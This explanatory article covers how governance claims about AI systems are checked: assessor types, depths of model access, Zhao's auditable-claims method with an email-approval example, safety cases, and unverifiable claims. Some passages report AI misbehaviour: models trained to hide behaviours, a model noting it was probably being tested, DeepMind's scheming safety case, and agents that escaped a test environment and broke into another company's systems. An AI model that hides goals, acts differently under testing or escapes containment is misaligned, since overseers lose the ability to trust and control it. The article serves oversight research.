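# What counts as evidence for AI governance claims, and how independent assessors get access to it

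## What governance claims are and who checks them

A governance claim is a statement by a developer (a company that makes AI models) or an operator (a firm that runs a system built on a model) about how it builds, tests, controls or oversees an AI system. Companies say, for instance, that they tested a model before releasing it, or that a person approves what it does. An assessor is a person or body outside the developer that checks such claims, and may be called an auditor, evaluator or certifier.

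Outside checks are routine for company accounts and electrical goods but new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large companies have told the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

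Governance claims differ in what it would take to check them. For example, a developer's statement that "we tested this model for cyberattack skills before release" is a claim about a system and its history. If it is true, somebody ran particular tests on a particular version, and dated files should exist.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a claim about a process. A firm says of its AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending email, that "a person approves every external email". The word "every" makes this claim hard to establish, because a thousand approved emails are not enough to prove it and a single unapproved one refutes it.

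A developer might also claim that "the model has no hidden objective", meaning that training has not left the model pursuing a goal it conceals. No file records the absence of such a goal, so the assessor has to search for one and then judge how good the search was.

### Evidence, verification and assurance

Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim is true. Brundage and colleagues list dozens of sources, from a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) to board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. These sources are not equally good. Zhao points out that an agent's configuration shows what it could do, so establishing what it did requires the record of a run. It also matters who wrote the record and who could change it. In the email case, the agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log. If only the agent's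 log mentions an approval, the assessor is relying on the system under examination.

Evidence must be measured against what auditors call criteria. For the email claim, the criterion is a written policy stating what counts as approval. Zhao takes this approach from general auditing standards, under which practitioners ask, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence.

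Verification means finding out whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation means measuring or characterising a system. For example, an assessor who runs a set of hacking exercises on a model is evaluating it, while one who establishes that the developer ran those exercises before the release date, on the version it later sold, is verifying the developer's claim. Even if the model does badly at hacking, which is reassuring, the claim about testing could be false. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors have mostly evaluated the most capable models and seldom verified claims about them, partly because companies' claims have been too vague to verify.

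An audit may contain both. It is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims against evidence. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the result gives to those who rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring it on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The UK government uses the term differently, applying it in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) to the whole activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is.

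Auditability is a property of both the system and the organisation around it. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish it from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how the system reaches its decisions). An email agent may be auditable for approvals even if nobody can explain its model, provided that the gateway and the permission server keep good records.

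### First, second and third parties

Product standards classify checkers by their role in a transaction. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, an introduction from the US standards agency, defines the first party as the supplier, the second party as the purchaser or user, and the third party as an independent body with no stake in their dealings. Government has a separate role. Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) also counts potential customers deciding whether to rely on a supplier as second parties. So a developer that attacks its own model to find weaknesses does first-party checking, and a hospital that tries out a diagnostic model before buying it does second-party checking.

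Writers on AI have not kept to this usage. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) stays close to it, treating the second party as a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency that checks for bias in a product it is buying. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts any contractor of the developer as a second party, including the "big four" accounting firms, and counts only bodies with no contract with the developer as third parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm an "external" auditor and keeps "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the audited organisation has not hired.

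An audit firm paid by a developer may therefore be called a third party in one document and a second party in another. The definition is disputed partly because a firm that depends on a client for fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" broadly, to include hired firms, and want disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors. Anyone who reads "third-party tested" in a model's documentation should find out who paid for the testing and who set its scope.

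### How far into the model an assessor can see

Black-box access means sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs, much as a customer does. Assessors can use it to learn what design documents cannot show, such as how the finished product responds to a request for working attack code.

Grey-box access also lets an assessor see some of the model's internals. These may include its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), the probabilities it assigned to different words, or some of its activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs). An assessor who can read the chain of thought may discover that a model gave a harmless answer after writing that it was probably facing a test, which the answer alone would not reveal.

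An assessor with white-box access can see and change all of a model's internals, including its weights. The assessor can therefore change how strongly a concept is represented inside the network, keep the input the same, and see whether the decision changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes one such method, in which the assessor adds a steering vector, a pattern of activations that represents a concept, while the model is computing. The method often indicated substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, showed little. A second black-box test, which varied the inputs differently, supported the white-box result, so an assessor who knew what to test for could also detect the bias from outside.

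How much an assessor gains from deeper access to a model depends on what it is checking. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to do an assessor's work, varying the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the network doing the checking. Extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups. Access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most. For detecting lies by language models, the first step into the hidden layers mattered, and data and computing power helped modestly. The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the figures will not transfer to a commercial system.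 It is still plausible that assessors need deeper access when they have more reason to distrust the outputs they get through the interface.

The evidence is also mixed on whether white-box access helps assessors check the claim about hidden objectives, where it might be expected to help most. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess, and set an AI agent to investigate them. White-box tools could help, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. An assessor who searches a real model and finds nothing should therefore ask how often the same search succeeds on models known to hide something. Even that rate may mislead if the real model acquired its objective in some other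 way.

Much of the evidence for governance claims is outside the model. Brundage and colleagues call access to training data, source code, documentation, logs and organisational records "outside-the-box" access. An assessor who had all the weights of the email agent's model still couldn't tell from them whether anyone approved the message sent on 6 March. Terms for these kinds of access also vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions but none of the model's internals. A firm that deploys someone else's model is usually in this position. Because "grey-box" has more than one meaning, an assessor's report should list what the assessor received.

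### The assessors and what they see

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches each kind of checker to its typical access. Internal teams have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box access, and outside researchers and users have black-box access. This seems to overstate the access outsiders get to the leading developers' systems.

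Government institutes and non-profit evaluators have had the most access to unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and found problems that the developers then addressed. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research have run pilots with developers. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that this deeper access had consisted of testing through the API, limited non-public documentation, some chain of thought, versions of models with fewer refusals, private company statements, and one staff interview. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals.

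Commercial audit firms, unlike technical evaluators, specialize in governance, internal controls and the supporting paperwork, so they mostly examine records. Some developers already hire them for SOC 2 examinations, which are standard reviews of a company's security controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that auditing and technical evaluation skills are both necessary, and that neither alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but the argument holds regardless of that interest. One new offering pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

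Certification bodies decide whether a product or organisation meets a written standard. Under the EU's AI Act, these are "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate. Verma and colleagues explain that, for certain high-risk systems, notified bodies examine technical documentation and risk management and carry out tests. Oversight of the assessors themselves is weak. The UK government counted over 524 companies in its AI assurance market, and found in September 2025 that no accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

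Academic researchers generally have the same access to the public product as any other customer. They see less than other assessors, but they choose their own questions and do not need the developer's permission to publish.

### Why publication does not settle the matter

The people who use these findings need different information from them. A regulator needs to know whether a company complied with a rule. A buyer, according to Desai, needs to know who did the assessment, whether they had the expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Insurers need comparable data to set prices, and some now exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether. The public mostly gets a summary and cannot ask follow-up questions.

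It would help if developers published more of their evidence for all these people to read, but some of it ought to stay private. Logs contain customers' data, and a detailed account of how a model could assist a biological attack is useful to an attacker. Companies also withhold information for less defensible reasons. The UK government found that firms may refuse information to assessors because they put commercial delivery first or do not realise what risks their systems pose.

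Published evidence can also fail to settle a disagreement, because interpreting it takes both expertise and an agreed criterion. US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarm rates differed by race, and the developer replied that its scores satisfied a different test of fairness, calibration across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show how analysts with the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has set the criterion.

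A company also decides which tests go into its report and how to describe them, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether it softened or dropped a bad result. Involving outsiders does not solve this problem if the company sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

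The alternative is to let an independent assessor read the confidential material and publish a conclusion. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued early on for giving third-party auditors "privileged and secured access" to private information so they could check developers' claims. METR has done a little of this. It read an unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of the published version could not judge.

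The drawback of this arrangement is that the public must now trust the assessor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that assessors who depend on a developer's goodwill for future access may assess it too leniently. Confidential checking is better than publication alone only where the assessor is free to report bad news and publishes enough about its scope and methods for others to judge the work.

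For any governance claim, an assessor has to ask what evidence would settle it and who can see that evidence. The email claim is hard to check mainly because the operator holds the evidence, which is a set of ordinary logs. With the hidden objective, the main difficulty is knowing what evidence would settle the claim. Even if a developer opened every file and every weight, the assessor might still not know what finding would be enough.

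## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

An assessor cannot choose evidence for a claim without knowing what would make it false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* introduced this idea to AI governance in 2020 under the name "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which requires mathematical proof. According to the report, developers typically claim, for example, that they run their AI systems on secure cloud services and that they will act in line with society's interests. Evidence can bear on the first claim once somebody has defined "secure", but it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the second. The report acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified. It also warned that developers who cannot check each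 other's claims may cut corners to avoid falling behind.

The 2020 definition doesn't require anyone to say in advance which evidence would settle a claim, so the operator and the assessor can end up arguing about that after seeing the records. Zhao proposed a stricter standard in October 2026. Under this standard, a claim about an AI agent is auditable when it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each of them, and a rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The assessor must be able to obtain the records, and all four elements must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these elements.

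### Three verdicts

Many governance claims have the form "every action of this kind met the policy". For these, Zhao's decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied. In all other cases it is undecidable, and the assessor has to name the missing record.

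The third verdict, "undecidable", comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier framework that judges single actions. The paper proves that if a log's format has no field for something a rule depends on, nobody can tell from that log whether the rule was followed, however many events it contains. For example, a log of a million tool calls with no field for approvals cannot show whether anyone approved any of them. An undecidable claim may still be true, and whether a reader should treat it as void is a separate question.

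Zhao proves in a simple model that a general claim is much easier to contradict than to support. In the model, the agent and the team that runs it write one log. They may leave things out of it, but they never add invented actions. Systems outside their control keep their own accurate logs.

Suppose the agent sends three emails, of which only the first two have approval, and omits the third from its log. The log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails. The claim "every email was approved" is false in the first case and true in the second, so the only safe verdict for an assessor who reads only this log is "undecidable". Signing the log does not help, since a signature covers only the entries that exist. To support the claim, the assessor needs a record that would have included the third email, such as the log of a gateway that all outgoing mail must pass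 through.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the permission log is complete for the relevant period, and the records show even one email that has no logged permission, the claim is false, whatever other records are missing. If the log is incomplete, someone may have given permission and the firm may have lost the record.

### The email case

Zhao works in detail through a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email", using records invented for teaching. The firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails documents out. The table compares the firm's claim with Zhao's restatement.

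| Element | Original statement | Restated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None named | Policy P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve a permission before the email goes out, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment |
| Actions and period | "Every external email", no dates | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | None named | The agent's log, written by the agent; the permission log, written by the server that issues permissions; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
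| Decision rule | None | The gateway's log, if complete, shows what went out; each email must match an approved permission |

A permission identifies an attachment by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so approval of one document cannot be reused for another. Permissions that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One permission may cover several documents for the same recipient.

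The restated claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, although an agent could paste confidential text into the body of a message. It also lets a person approve a batch of documents at once, which some readers of the original would not expect. An operator could advertise the broad claim and submit only the narrow one for checking. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that cryptographic and statistical methods of verifying AI companies' claims rest on simplifying assumptions that leave loopholes for dishonest developers, and that people may then trust the results too much. Zhao's method relies on ordinary records, but it carries a similar risk. An assessor should therefore keep the original wording next to the restatement and list everything that was dropped.

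Zhao then considers five states of the evidence.

**In State A, the assessor sees only the configuration.** It lists the tools the agent may use and includes an approval step set up by the firm. The tool list also shows that the agent can email any domain, although its task involves only one outside law firm. That is useful to know, but the configuration does not record emails, so the assessor cannot decide whether the March claim is true.

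**In State B, three records agree.** On 4 March the agent logged an email, tx-19, and the permission it relied on. The permission server recorded a user approving that permission three seconds earlier, for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery one second after the agent's entry, with a matching hash that it computed itself. This email complied with P-7, but the March claim is not yet supported because the assessor still has to match every other delivery in the same way.

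**State C (confirmation without permission).** On 6 March the agent sent the email tx-23 to a press address, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the chat interface, but it lists no permission. The permission server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a permission, and it contains none for this email. So tx-23 violated the policy, which contradicts the March claim.

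P-7 requires a permission from the server, so the operator cannot rebut the violation by pointing to a click on "confirm" that the agent's own interface recorded. If P-7 had accepted confirmations in the chat, the same evidence would not have shown a violation. The policy therefore has to be settled before anyone looks at the emails, or the operator could loosen it after seeing tx-23.

**State D: a missing record.** The agent's entry for another email, tx-31, names no permission and lacks the identifier that would link it to other logs. The firm lost the permission server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record shows a permission, but one may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao says reporting a violation here would be an error. The assessor should report the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

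**State E: a valid log and an extra email.** The agent's log is signed, each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, and the signatures and links are valid. But the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The permission server has no permission for the fourth email, but the claim covers only emails sent by the agent, so the verdict for this email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

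The evidence contradicts the March claim only because of the email tx-23. Even if that email had complied, the claim would have lacked support until someone matched every March delivery to a permission.

The three logs come from different sources within the firm. The identity team exports the permission log, and the IT department exports the gateway log. Having separate sources protects the assessor against a faulty agent or a careless team, but much less against management that wants to mislead. An assessor who suspects this would want a record from outside the firm, for instance from the recipients.

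Nobody has yet shown how well the method works in practice. Zhao did not test it but describes how one could, by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often assessors reach the right verdict. The number of false accusations would be especially useful to know, because the rule for contradiction depends on the assessor correctly judging that a log is complete.

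### What the records cannot show

Even with every record, the assessor in the email case could not tell what the approver understood. The permission log shows that somebody signed in to an account and approved a recipient and a file, but not whether they opened the file. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations doesn't show that they do either. Requiring a click for every email could encourage people to approve without thinking, which is one argument for letting them approve emails in batches.

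The verdict also does not establish legal responsibility. Other common claims have limits too. An operator may say that its agent "discloses no identifying information", but whether a passage identifies someone depends on its meaning, which cannot be determined from any field in a log. An operator that claims to log every external action can compare its log with a gateway's, but the comparison will miss any action that bypassed both.

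### Splitting a broad claim into smaller ones

"Our model is safe to deploy" cannot be restated as a single auditable claim, because no record would settle it. Safety engineers split such claims into smaller ones. A common method is claims-arguments-evidence, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* borrowed from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries. A claim is an assertion about the system. Evidence might be a test result, a design document or a record of past use. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Together they form a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

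Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how this could work for cyberattacks. In simplified form, their argument descends like this:

1. The model poses no unacceptable risk if the developer deploys it.
2. It poses no unacceptable risk in any one domain, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.
3. Within the cyber domain, it poses no unacceptable risk of either conventional or novel attacks.
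4. For conventional attacks, it gives no dangerous help in any important combination of attacker, method and target. For example, it does not enable a technical person without security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
5. It performs below a set threshold on hacking exercises that stand in for that work.
6. In a particular test, it scored no higher than the apprentice's baseline.

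The steps from the first claim to the fourth use decomposition, which divides a claim into parts. The next step uses substitution, which replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to test. An assessor can make the last claim auditable by specifying the model version, the exercises, the threshold and the records of the test runs.

Each step also needs a side-claim, a supporting assumption without which the step fails. The second claim establishes the first only if the list of domains is complete and the acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The exercises can stand in for real attacks only if they are realistic enough. The score is informative only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues also record "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure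 may choose tasks the model does badly on.

Much of the uncertainty therefore ends up in the side-claims, which helps people see exactly where they disagree. But an assessor who has confirmed only the last claim has only confirmed a test score, and should not let a developer present that as confirmation that the model is safe. The template also suits only models that do badly on the exercises. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model reliably behaves well despite being able to cause harm.

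*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the template from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. For novel cyberattacks, the template goes from the claim to the evidence with no argument in between, and the evidence is a set of plans to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and withdraw the model in an emergency. The critics are right that this leaves a gap. A monitoring plan does not show that the risk is acceptable without an argument that the developer would notice an attack and respond in time, and Goemans and colleagues themselves list the possibility that the developer might not.

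Feakins and colleagues have a broader objection to the phrase "safe to deploy". They argue that in aerospace, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. A safety case that starts with tests on a finished model leaves out most of those decisions, and may become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision. An assessor should therefore split "safe to deploy" into claims about how the developer built the model and claims about how it performed.

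### A published safety case with an unclear claim

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an outside review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and setting out the argument clearly, but found that the main claim was missing much of what they needed to check it.

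DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written in another paper that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers had to define it themselves, and settled on roughly a billion dollars of losses, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that would let it act. The claim was also worded inconsistently, since the model was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm in the abstract but incapable of it without qualification in the diagram of the argument.

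These gaps are mostly in policy and scope, the first two elements of Zhao's definition, and they limited what the reviewers could conclude. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the stealth of a highly skilled human on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the stealth needed to cause harm in actual use. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the document to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise. The gaps would matter less if it was a research exercise.

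A precisely worded claim may still be impossible to check. Suppose a developer states that its coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. This is more precise than "safe" because it specifies a period and a threshold. But Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical thresholds because they thought nobody could yet evaluate them reliably for the most advanced AI. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer calculated the number. If the developer has no good answer, a vaguer claim with better evidence may be more useful.

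### How many published claims can be checked

Two studies presented at a machine learning conference in 2026 tried to measure how checkable published claims are. One of them, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on six criteria, to see whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. An outsider could do so for 21% of the claims, or about 13. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what the evaluation had used. Developers could fix the first two by writing more carefully, without giving anyone more access.

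Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards (the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models. It rated each claim on a three-point scale based on OECD policy principles.

| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
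|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims did worst, which is discouraging, since they are often the ones that matter most to a regulator or a buyer.

The two headline figures are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could validate a claim from what the developer had released. Mahule graded how well the disclosures supported each claim, and two-fifths of the sample fell into a middle category. Moving some of those claims to the category above or below would change the result considerably. The sources differ too. Anyone can publish a model card on Hugging Face, so Mahule's figures may not reflect the largest developers well, and HELM reports come from a university project that evaluates other people's models.

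Chaudhury describes the study as a proof of concept, and its sample is small. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 13% and 33%. The real uncertainty is larger, because claims from the same document tend to share the same faults. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for well-supported claims, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. That interval accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that another person would have rated the same claims differently.

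This last problem may be the most serious. Somebody has to decide what counts as a single claim, whether its wording is ambiguous and whether its support is adequate, and reasonable people will disagree about many cases. Each study names one author, so before relying on either percentage, a reader should find out how many people rated each claim independently and how often they agreed.

Neither study measured whether the claims were true, or whether an assessor with confidential access could have checked them. The restated email claim would fail Chaudhury's test because the firm's logs are private, but it meets Zhao's definition if the assessor can obtain them. Conversely, a developer might publish everything needed to reproduce a test score that has little bearing on safety. The figures are best read as rough estimates of how much the public can check using published documents alone.

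## Whether an unverifiable claim should count as void

If an outsider can validate only about a fifth of developers' published claims, as Chaudhury's small sample suggests, anyone who relies on such claims needs a policy for the rest. One option is to treat a claim that nobody can verify as void. People who favour something like this have different versions in mind, and some are much easier to defend than others.

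Suppose a developer says its model has a safeguard that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but offers nothing an assessor could check. One reader might conclude that the safeguard doesn't work. Another might ignore the statement and rely on other information. A regulator might refuse to let the developer release the model, and a court might penalise the developer for making the statement.

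### Four readings of the rule

It is usually a mistake to conclude that an unverifiable claim is false. A missing record counts against the safeguard only if a working safeguard would normally have produced one and the developer would normally have shown it. Zhao's method gives the verdict "undecidable" in such cases, and financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence disclaim an opinion instead of declaring the accounts wrong. Assuming the worst is reasonable in special cases, however. US drug law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker refuses an inspection. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers should think badly of a seller who could cheaply prove its product's quality but stays silent.

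**The claim gets no weight.** On this reading, the decision-maker proceeds as if the developer had said nothing. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) comes close to this, proposing that each use of an AI system require a digital licence. The licensing body would score the system on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The scores would come from tests and documents, so a vendor's word that its system is unbiased would add nothing without an evaluation report. The proposal is not entirely consistent, because it also accepts as evidence model cards and declarations of legal compliance, which developers typically write themselves.

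Some proposals allow permission to be refused when evidence is missing. The AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), a framework from three US advocacy groups, would make companies prove that their systems are not harmful at each stage of development and use. It is modelled on drug approval, where only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. The framework never calls a claim void. It applies the burden of proof to the product, so a company would have to meet it even if it claimed nothing. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes the framework with approval and adds that developers should prove their systems perform as claimed. Under Saparning's scheme, the licensing body either denies permission or passes the case to a person if any required evidence is missing.

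**Making the claim is an offence.** Consumer protection law in the US and the EU treats some claims this way. Saparning writes that "authorisation with unverifiable evidence is fraud", but this is about the body that grants permission, not the developer that makes the claim. It is also an exaggeration, because fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, and an official who trusts a bad document may only be careless.

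Someone can accept one of these readings and reject the others. A regulator could believe that a safeguard probably works and still refuse permission, because a model that might help somebody build a weapon requires more certainty. A law could also punish a firm for an unsupported claim that later turns out to be true.

### What a bare claim is worth

The main argument for giving an unverifiable claim no weight is that firms would make it whether or not it was true. Suppose that half of 2,000 firms have a working safeguard, and that 95% of the firms with one say they have it, as do 90% of the firms without. That makes 950 true claims and 900 false ones. The chance that a firm making the claim has a working safeguard is therefore 950 in 1,850, or about 51%, barely higher than the 50% chance for a firm picked at random.

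Now suppose an assessor tests the safeguards of all the firms that made the claim, using a check that passes 90% of working safeguards and 10% of failing ones. 855 firms with a working safeguard and 90 without one will pass, so a firm that passes has about a 90% chance (855 in 945) of having a working safeguard.

These figures follow from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how often the evidence appears when the claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. It is 95/90, or about 1.06, for the bare claim and 90/10, or 9, for the check. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, so giving the bare claim zero weight loses almost nothing.

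These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many firms without a safeguard are willing to claim one. If the threat of punishment reduced that share from 90% to 20%, there would be 950 true claims and 200 false ones, and the claim alone would raise the estimate to 83%. A signed statement to a regulator that can punish false statements may therefore deserve some weight even when the same statement in a blog post deserves none.

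Giving a claim no weight is different from assuming it is false. If 90% of firms in an industry had working safeguards, an assessor who ignored a firm's claim to have them would still put the chance that it was true at 90%, because that was the estimate before the firm made the claim.

A firm's refusal to be checked is also evidence. Suppose that 30% of claimants with a working safeguard refuse the check, perhaps to protect trade secrets, and 60% of those without one refuse. Then 285 firms with a safeguard and 540 without one refuse, and the chance that a refusing firm has a safeguard falls from 51% to 35%. The refusal makes the claim less likely to be true but doesn't rule it out. If no check exists, no firm has refused anything and the estimate stays at 51%. An assessor should therefore record whether the developer withheld evidence or nobody knows how to produce it.

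### When silence is bad news

Grossman and Milgrom's argument can justify a much harsher view of silence. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and sellers know the quality of their own products and can prove it to buyers for free. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If buyers assume that silent sellers average 50, every seller above 50 gains by proving its quality. The remaining silent sellers then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain, and buyers are right to treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

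The argument fails if proof is expensive. Suppose proving quality costs a seller the equivalent of *c* points, and all sellers below quality *t* stay silent. Buyers expect an average quality of *t*/2 from them. A seller at the cut-off does equally well by proving its quality or staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. At a cost of 10, only sellers below 20 stay silent, but at 30, everyone below 60 does, including many with decent products. At 50 or more, nobody proves anything, so buyers learn nothing from silence.

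The argument also fails if the seller may have no proof to give. If half of all sellers cannot prove their quality, whatever it is, then by the same reasoning the average quality of a silent seller is about 41, not far below the overall average of 50. This is because buyers cannot tell which silent sellers are hiding low quality and which have no proof.

How much an assessor can infer from a developer's silence therefore depends on the claim. A developer that says it tested a model before release should have dated files, which it can easily show to an assessor in confidence. If it declines without a good reason, the assessor should be suspicious. But even an honest developer doesn't know how to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Many claims fall between these two, such as those that would take weeks of expert testing to support. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate how hard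 these claims are to prove, so the assessor should estimate the difficulty independently.

### The US rule on unsupported advertising

US advertising law already contains a version of the void rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained that such a claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that consumers would be less likely to rely on it if they knew the advertiser had none. A firm that fails to "possess and rely upon a reasonable basis for objective claims" therefore breaks the law, even if the claim is true.

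Evidence that a firm gathers after making a claim does not excuse the firm for lacking evidence at the time. The FTC may still consider the later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether gaps in the original evidence matter, and how broad an order to impose.

To decide how much evidence is reasonable, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of producing evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement says "tests prove", the firm must have the tests. Claims about safety features face a stricter standard. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* calls for scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable.

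A statement on a marketing page that a model "passed independent safety tests" looks like an objective claim of this kind, while "we take safety seriously" probably does not. The rule covers advertising and promotion, so it may not apply to a technical paper or a letter to a regulator.

The FTC has barred two AI companies from making certain claims about their products without evidence. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to *FTC Reaches Settlement Over Generative AI Detection Claims*, an article from the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The FTC ordered Workado not to advertise the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. IntelliVision had claimed that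 its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias, according to the FTC's case summary, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*. The FTC prohibited it from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing.

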